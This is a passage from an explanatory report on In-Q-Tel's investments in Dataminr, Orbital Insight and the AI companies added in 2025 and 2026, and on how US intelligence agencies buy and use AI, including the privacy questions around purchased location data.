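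Some of the new functions make Dataminr's 2016 assurances harder to apply. The product has a historical search feature, though it may cover only past alerts and not the raw posts that Dataminr said government customers could not search. A new app also combines Dataminr's alerts with government data in Palantir's software, where an agency could do analysis that Dataminr's own product does not allow.

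First Alert's customers include the militaries of 18 countries and more than 100 US government organizations, according to Intelligence Community News' *Dataminr launches First Alert Advanced*. Dataminr also serves over 1,500 newsrooms and sells corporate security and cyber defense products, according to its *Examining the Vulnpocalypse and Defensive Responses* (2026). It bought the mapping company WatchKeeper and the crisis-response company Krizo in 2021. Dataminr has since followed Recorded Future into cybersecurity, agreeing in October 2025 to pay $290 million for ThreatConnect, which sells information about hackers.

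Investors valued Dataminr at $700 million in early 2015. According to Dataminr, it raised $475 million in 2021 at a valuation of $4.1 billion. Most of the $485 million it raised in 2025 was convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares.

### How Orbital Insight counts objects from space

James Crawford, who had worked on Google Books and NASA's Mars rovers, founded Orbital Insight in California in 2013. The company analyzed satellite images and location data to learn about activity on the ground, work known as geospatial analytics. In-Q-Tel first invested in it in August 2015, according to In-Q-Tel's *Orbital Insight*.

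In June 2016, Orbital Insight announced a development agreement with In-Q-Tel and a $15 million funding round. Together they added $20 million to its funding, according to In-Q-Tel's *Orbital Insight Announces $20 Million Investment Led by GV* (2016). That leaves $5 million from In-Q-Tel, which matches the figure ExecutiveBiz reported and is more than In-Q-Tel usually spent on a company. The leaked list, from a meeting that February, had no "Contract" beside Orbital Insight's name. In-Q-Tel seems to have bought a stake first and paid for government work once it knew the company better.

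George Hoyem of In-Q-Tel said in the announcement that people could no longer process the volume of images from small satellites and aircraft. Tucker reported that In-Q-Tel's head of AI named Orbital Insight in 2017 as the example of image recognition.

To teach software to count cars, people label the cars in a large set of images, and a neural network learns what the labeled objects have in common. The software then cuts each new image into small tiles, and the network marks likely cars in every tile and gives each a score. The software discards the low-scoring marks, removes duplicates where a car lies across two tiles, and counts the rest. To count ships or aircraft, it needs labeled examples of those too.

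A count can be useful even if it is too low. If the software always misses 10% of cars, it will report 900 when there are 1,000 and 1,080 when there are 1,200, so the reported increase will be 20%, the same as the real one. The comparison fails if the share of missed cars changes, for example because of haze or snow.

The results also depend on which images are compared. SpaceNews printed an Orbital Insight image showing 1,131 cars on a Beijing ring road on April 20, 2020, compared with 500 on March 1. The company attributed the difference to the pandemic. But March 1 was a Sunday and April 20 was a Monday, so ordinary weekday traffic may explain some of the increase.

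#### Measuring oil from shadows

Many large oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil and sinks as the tank empties. In sunlight, the tank's wall casts a shadow on the ground outside, and the length of that shadow depends on the wall's full height. The wall also casts a shadow onto the roof, and the length of that one depends only on how much of the wall is above the oil.

If the wall has height H, the oil has depth h and the sun is at angle θ above the horizon, the outer shadow is H/tan θ long and the inner shadow is (H − h)/tan θ long. Dividing one by the other removes the angle, so the software does not need to know the time of day:

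Share filled = h/H = 1 − (inner shadow ÷ outer shadow)

A tank with an inner shadow of 6 meters and an outer shadow of 20 meters is 70% full (1 − 6/20 = 0.7). If it can hold 500,000 barrels, it contains about 350,000.

Orbital Insight tracked about 25,000 of these tanks and sold the results to oil traders. In 2016 it announced a product that estimated how much oil China was storing (Sensors and Systems). An intelligence agency could use the same estimate to see whether a country was building up reserves before a war or sanctions. The method does not work for tanks with fixed roofs or for oil stored underground.

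#### Resolution, cloud and timing

Resolution limits both methods. An error of half a meter in the inner shadow would put the tank between 67.5% and 72.5% full, but an error of three meters would put it between 55% and 85%. Random errors partly cancel out across thousands of tanks, so a national total can be more reliable than the figure for one site. A typical car is about nine pixels long in an image with half-meter pixels, but less than two pixels long in one with three-meter pixels. The software cannot reliably count cars at the lower resolution, although it can still find a large ship.

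Satellites also miss events between passes. If a satellite passes over a port once every three days, it has a one-in-six chance of photographing a ship that stays there for 12 hours. If cloud hides the port on half of the passes, the chance falls to one in 12. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in the dark, and in 2017 Orbital Insight worked with the Defense Innovation Unit on software to analyze radar images.

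Orbital Insight got its images from several companies, including DigitalGlobe and Airbus. No single supplier had as much power over it as Twitter had over Dataminr. But it had to pay for the images, and some suppliers could offer analysis themselves.

### Phone locations and the sale to Privateer

By 2016 Orbital Insight's customers included more than 60 asset managers and several US government agencies. In 2018 it and the Italian company e-GEOS began supplying the US government with flood maps.

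Orbital Insight later added location data from smartphones, which can reveal activity that satellite images do not show. If a refinery normally has 400 phones inside its fence on a weekday and the number falls to 150, the plant may have shut down part of its operations. Traders used such counts to look for problems at refineries.

The privacy objection is that people have not agreed to let a trader or a government follow their phones. Orbital Insight answered that the data was anonymized and contained no names. This protection is limited, because a phone that spends every night at one house and every day at one office can usually belong to only one person. A count of phones at a refinery reveals much less than the movements of each phone, but someone has to hold the movement data to produce the count.

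In October 2023, the independent journalist Jack Poulson reported a more serious allegation. A former employee told him that the company's main income came from Indonesia's state intelligence agency, which was tracking West Papuans. West Papua has a long-running independence movement. The claim rests on one unnamed source, but it shows why a customer's purpose matters as much as removing names.

By then Orbital Insight was close to bankruptcy, despite its In-Q-Tel investment and government customers. It had raised about $130 million, but Poulson reported that it had cut its valuation to $50 million to seek an emergency loan of $3 million, and had obtained only $500,000.

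Privateer, which tracks satellites and debris in orbit and was co-founded by Steve Wozniak of Apple, announced on May 6, 2024 that it had bought Orbital Insight. The companies did not disclose the price, according to MergerLinks' *Privateer completed the acquisition of Orbital Insight* (2024). Privateer had just raised $56.5 million, and Orbital Insight became its wholly owned subsidiary, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *Privateer Completes Series A Round and Acquires Orbital Insight* (2024). Via Satellite's *Steve Wozniak's Privateer Acquires Orbital Insight* (2024) reported that Privateer planned to combine Orbital Insight's TerraScope platform with its own satellite-tracking software. In late 2025, Privateer was offering geospatial data to governments, banks and energy companies.

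### Buying data instead of collecting it

US law protects phone locations more than public posts or satellite images of foreign sites. Officials can generally read public posts without a warrant, and the government has long photographed foreign sites with its own satellites. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. The case did not concern data that brokers sell, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for data it could buy.

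Supporters of such purchases can argue, as Inglis did about Twitter, that an agency should be able to buy what any hedge fund can. But a hedge fund cannot arrest anyone, and a warrant requirement means little if an agency can avoid it by paying a broker. These objections are strongest for phone locations. For public posts, the purchase mainly lets an agency monitor more of them, since no team of officers could read hundreds of millions of tweets a day.

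In Dataminr's case, the limit on the CIA came from Twitter's policy. Brennan asked for more cooperation "consistent with our legal authorities", which suggests he saw no legal obstacle to using the alerts. Twitter could decide which agencies to cut off, and could have reversed a decision at any time without asking a court or the people whose posts it sold.

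## The AI investments of 2025 and 2026 and the agencies' stated priorities

In-Q-Tel first backed the five companies above between 2004 and 2017. By contrast, many of the AI companies it has backed more recently make chips, data-center equipment or simulations, and few work mainly with text or satellite images. Yet the CIA says it wants AI that helps analysts write, and the government now buys general-purpose models directly from the companies that build them.

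### The portfolio in 2017 and 2024

In 2017 Charlie Greenbacker named one company as an example for each of In-Q-Tel's three AI interests: Orbital Insight for image recognition, Primer for language processing and Celect for prediction. Celect sold software that forecast which products shoppers would buy.

After Russia had invaded Ukraine, researchers tested whether the same software could forecast world events by giving it a large database of news stories. It predicted with high confidence that negative news about security in Ukraine would steadily increase in early spring 2014, and Tucker reported that this was correct. Although the software wasn't given the outcome, the researchers already knew it and could have picked Ukraine because the news there had become much worse. A single success also doesn't show how often the software would raise false alarms elsewhere. Ukraine was already in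 crisis by February 2014, so a simple rule that bad news continues might have done just as well. Kallus's protest forecasts were a better test because they covered many countries and included quiet periods.

By 2024, AI was the largest category among the companies on In-Q-Tel's website. Sherwood News counted 16 that provided infrastructure for running AI models, about 28% of the AI group, which implies about 57 AI companies in total. Another eight analyzed satellite images or other remote-sensing data. The group still included language companies. In 2023 In-Q-Tel had invested in Behavioral Signals, which analyzes voices and advertises that it can detect stress and intent to do harm.

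These two accounts are hard to compare because Greenbacker gave examples and Sherwood News made a count. In 2016, In-Q-Tel had invested in Databricks, which sells a platform for storing data and building AI. So it already had an interest in infrastructure when Greenbacker named his three areas, though he did not include it.

### The companies added from summer 2025 to spring 2026

In-Q-Tel's *Quarterly Recap Blog* names companies that have joined the portfolio. The four lists from summer 2025 to spring 2026 have 35 entries for 34 companies, because EdgeCortix appears in both fall and winter. Sorted by main business, 16 of the 34 are AI companies:

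| Main business | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | **16** |
| Chips, servers and data centers for AI | EdgeCortix, Eridu, Mueon, Prometheus Hyperscale, Starcloud, Sygaldry, Syntiant | 7 |
| World models and synthetic data | Bifrost AI, Odyssey | 2 |
| AI laboratories | Lila Sciences, Sakana AI | 2 |
| Cybersecurity | Armadin, Cylake | 2 |
| Other AI software | Glimpse Engineering (battery inspection), Rune Technologies (logistics), Sedai (cloud management) | 3 |
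| **Other technology** | | **18** |
| Energy, batteries and vehicles | Edge, Factorial, Harbinger Motors, Inertia, Noble Gas Systems, Rincell | 6 |
| Space and drones | Firestorm, SkySafe, TRL11, Vast | 4 |
| Biology and medicine | bitBiome, Elegen, Synchron | 3 |
| Electronics manufacturing and inspection | EUV Tech, Fonontech, Xarion | 3 |
| Quantum processors | Diraq, QuantWare | 2 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Sedai, for example, could count as infrastructure, which would raise that group from seven to eight.

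Seven of the 16 new AI companies (44%) are infrastructure companies, compared with 28% in 2024. With so few companies, the increase could easily be due to chance. If each new company had a 28% chance of being an infrastructure company, a group of 16 would include seven or more about one time in eight. The absence of new satellite-image companies could also be due to chance. They made up about 14% of the AI group in 2024, and at that rate 16 new companies would include none about one time in 11. In-Q-Tel may also see less reason to add another satellite-image company when it already has eight.

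The type of infrastructure has changed as well. Databricks sells software, while most of the seven new companies build physical equipment.

### What the new AI companies do

#### Chips and data centers

EdgeCortix makes processors that use little power to run AI models on devices in the field instead of in a distant data center, an approach called edge computing.

A drone with a camera shows why this is useful. If it transmits video at 5 megabits per second, it sends 2.25 gigabytes an hour. If a chip on the drone finds the vehicles in the video and sends a 200-byte report on each, the reports on 1,000 vehicles total 200 kilobytes, about 11,000 times less. The drone can then work over a weak or jammed connection, and shorter transmissions make it harder for an enemy to locate. But a small chip can only run a small model, which will usually make more mistakes, and nobody can check the video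 until the drone returns.

Eridu and Mueon develop hardware for large data centers. Eridu is designing networking chips to reduce delays as the thousands of chips training a large model exchange results. If each training step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of waiting for data, halving the wait cuts the step from 100 to 90 milliseconds, so the same chips do about 11% more work. In-Q-Tel says Mueon combines computing, memory, power and cooling in compact units that a customer can add one at a time. That could suit an agency that needs its own secure computing but has little space, though In-Q-Tel does not say that an agency asked for it.

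#### World models and synthetic data

A world model is an AI system that learns, typically from video, how an environment behaves and can simulate what happens next in it. Odyssey builds world models for uses such as robotics and training people. Given a scene and an action, such as turning left at a corner, a world model predicts what the camera would see next, then uses that prediction to make the next one.

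Errors can build up in this process. If each simulated second had a 99% chance of staying realistic, a whole minute would stay realistic only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). A soldier might notice that a door had vanished, but a robot trained in the simulation could learn something false.

In a February 2026 post on its knowledge hub, In-Q-Tel described world models as the middle layer of "physical AI", between the sensors and the decision to act. Physical AI means AI that can do many jobs in the physical world. In-Q-Tel listed Odyssey that spring. As with biology, it may be ahead of its customers here.

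Bifrost AI generates artificial 3D scenes for training other AI systems. An agency that wants software to find a rare ship in satellite images may have only a dozen photographs to train it with. With a 3D model of the ship, a program can produce thousands of images in different weather and light, and label them automatically because it sets the ship's position in each one. The software may learn features that exist only in the artificial images, so the agency still has to test it on real ones.

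In-Q-Tel's interest in synthetic data predates the recent lists. AI.Reverie, which also made synthetic data, announced a partnership with In-Q-Tel in March 2019, according to Intelligence Community News.

#### AI laboratories

Sakana AI, in Tokyo, develops AI methods inspired by evolution and by groups of animals. In one method, software combines parts of existing models in many ways, keeps the combinations that perform best, and repeats the process. This can produce a new model without the cost of training one from scratch.

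Lila Sciences combines AI with automated laboratories for biology and materials research. The AI proposes an experiment, machines carry it out, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one. Neither laboratory's work matches a particular intelligence task as closely as Basis's name matching did. In-Q-Tel may be as interested in following their research as in bringing a product into an agency.

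#### Cybersecurity and logistics

Armadin's AI agents do "red teaming", which means attacking a customer's network with permission to find its weaknesses. An agent might find an outdated server, break into it, and use a password stored there to reach a more important system. A successful test attack shows a security team which flaws an attacker could actually use, which they could not learn from a list of 5,000 software flaws. Cylake sells AI-based security for organizations that cannot send their data to a public cloud.

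Rune Technologies makes TyrOS, which tracks supplies, equipment and people for military and intelligence operations, according to In-Q-Tel. It works offline, which matters in "contested logistics", the military's term for supplying forces that an enemy is trying to cut off. But if two disconnected units each reserve the last 500 liters of fuel at a depot, their records will conflict when they reconnect, and the software or an officer has to decide which unit gets the fuel.

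### Investments in language software continue

The four lists mainly cover new companies and can miss further investments in old ones, so they may overstate any loss of interest in language at In-Q-Tel. Deepgram, which turns speech into text, announced an investment and development agreement with In-Q-Tel in June 2020. It is on none of the lists, but Massinvestor's *In-Q-Tel*, a database page, includes its $130 million funding round of January 2026 among In-Q-Tel's recent deals.

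The database is not a strong source, since it counts only "more than 150" In-Q-Tel companies. But it also lists an $85 million round in October 2025 for HavocAI, which makes autonomous boats. In-Q-Tel itself calls HavocAI a portfolio company, though it too is missing from the lists. The database also includes Lilt, which translates text, and Twelve Labs, which makes video searchable, but does not date those investments.

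In-Q-Tel's investment total also suggests the lists are incomplete. In-Q-Tel announced its 800th investment in April 2025 and had made more than 850 by April 23, 2026, according to *IQT Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology* (Rubinson, 2026). That is about 50 investments in a year, while the four lists contain 35 entries for a period of similar length.

In-Q-Tel also does some language work itself. It built Snow Globe, an experimental system in which people and AI models play war games together. The CIA's digital directorate used it for a published study of how conversational AI could support human judgment. In-Q-Tel mentions the study in the same post as its fall investments.

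### Fewer and larger investments

In May 2026 Steve Bowsher told Axios that In-Q-Tel would concentrate on a smaller number of large bets in areas such as autonomy, contested logistics and critical infrastructure. In-Q-Tel had begun preparing people for the change in January and had consulted defense, intelligence and homeland security officials. Around a dozen employees lost their jobs or left as a result.

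Bowsher gave mainly military reasons. He said the administration wanted to put technology into use faster, and that in Ukraine a technique that worked one day could fail six weeks later. He also said the government should move much of its spending from the traditional contractors, which build a few expensive machines, to companies that can build large numbers of cheap unmanned ones. He expected "a couple of huge winners" among those companies, which is a reason to put more money into each.

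In-Q-Tel's investment limits have risen, but not by much. Slides from 2024 list a maximum of $3 million in total for an investment with a work program, while Rubinson's 2026 slides list a maximum of $5 million for a development agreement alone. The range for stakes without such an agreement has not changed. The Jerusalem Post reported in August 2026 that the investments were often under $3 million.

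It is too early to see the new strategy in the lists. The spring 2026 list has five companies, down from 16 in winter, but the summer 2025 list had three, well before the strategy changed. None of the five companies makes drones, and In-Q-Tel had probably agreed to some of the deals before May.

The October 2026 agreement with the Department of War supports the same conclusion. It covers six areas: applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy (such as laser weapons), and hypersonics (very fast missiles and aircraft). According to *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, the department wants prototypes in field trials with its military commands within 12 months and planned to start joint pilots within weeks.

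### What the intelligence agencies ask for and buy

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, published an AI strategy called *The AIM Initiative* in January 2019. It called for shared data and computing, followed by quick adoption of commercial AI for narrow tasks. Later research was meant to make AI more trustworthy, combine different kinds of data, and help machines make sense of events. In-Q-Tel's investments in companies such as Primer and Orbital Insight fit the plan to adopt commercial AI for narrow tasks.

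The CIA's recent statements are more ambitious, but they still concern language. Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their writing and check it against the agency's standards. He also said that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026).

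Cyber operations are another CIA priority. The agency turned its Center for Cyber Intelligence into a full mission center, and Ellis said cyber intelligence had helped US forces find and capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Otto, 2026, *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*). Armadin and Cylake fit this priority only in part, because they sell protection for a customer's own network, while Ellis was talking about gaining access to other people's networks.

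The agencies are also changing how they buy AI. The CIA has set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single contact for companies, and the office has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). The article also describes plans for an AI center at the NSA, the agency that intercepts communications. The center should be fully working by January 2027. A top NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

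The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave all the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly obtain the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also asked for a plan within 90 days for secure AI computing facilities. The Director of National Intelligence must make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis and help set up exchanges through which agencies can share data and models.

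The Pentagon, which includes the NSA and several other intelligence agencies, has made the largest known purchases. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to build prototypes for uses including military intelligence, according to contract documents obtained by The Intercept (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials said these tools would support intelligence, combat and office work, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

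The four contracts of 2025 could be worth up to $800 million together, more than five times what In-Q-Tel spent in the year to March 2024. Only part of that would pay for intelligence work, but even a small part would be much more than In-Q-Tel puts into a typical company.

Anthropic was not among the eight. It had declined to lift limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary then labeled its products a supply-chain risk, President Trump ordered agencies to phase them out, and Anthropic went to court. Without naming Anthropic, Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI. The June order requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. The intelligence agencies had faced a similar problem in 2016, when Twitter ended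 their access to Dataminr.

Start-ups can still sell language software to the agencies without In-Q-Tel's involvement. Lumbra, which a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer founded in 2025, coordinates AI agents on classified networks. It lets customers combine models from different companies and traces each claim an agent makes to its source, much as Primer's system does. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company won a multimillion-dollar contract with an unnamed intelligence agency two months after launching its product. In-Q-Tel is not among the three investors the article names.

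### New needs or new customers?

The portfolio may have changed because the intelligence agencies now need different things from AI. The focus on data centers fits this explanation, since the June order calls for secure computing facilities and In-Q-Tel had listed Eridu and Prometheus Hyperscale two months earlier. Cybersecurity also fits, although In-Q-Tel has invested in it from the start. Language does not fit, because the CIA wants more help with writing and analysis than it did in 2017, but In-Q-Tel has listed fewer companies that provide it.

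Another explanation is that In-Q-Tel's customers have changed. According to Rubinson's slides, ten government partners joined from 2023 to 2026, and eight of them are defense organizations, including the Army, the Navy and the Space Force. The others are the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Energy Department with its nuclear security agency. Kowal reported the Army agreement in September 2025, and Rune's logistics software appeared on a list the next month. In-Q-Tel must have been studying Rune before then, so the Army agreement probably did not cause that investment. But Bowsher's reasons for the new strategy were mostly about war, and contested logistics is a priority for both In-Q-Tel and the Department of War.

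Private investment in AI companies has also grown, from $211 billion in 2025 to about $488 billion in the first nine months of 2026, based on Crunchbase figures and one estimate in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. Greenbacker already thought in 2017 that AI start-ups did not need the intelligence community's money. A $5 million work program will have little influence on a company that builds general-purpose language models, and agencies can now buy those models directly. Such a program can matter more to a company that needs a first military customer or a place to test unusual equipment. The argument that it matters is weaker for Sakana AI and Lila Sciences, which can raise large sums without In-Q-Tel.

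New military customers therefore explain the interest in logistics and autonomy better than a change at the CIA, and direct purchases are the most likely reason for the shortage of new language companies. The data-center investments are harder to explain, because agencies want more computing and private investors are also funding many companies that provide it. In-Q-Tel's lists do not include the agency that sponsored each work program, which would help to settle the question.
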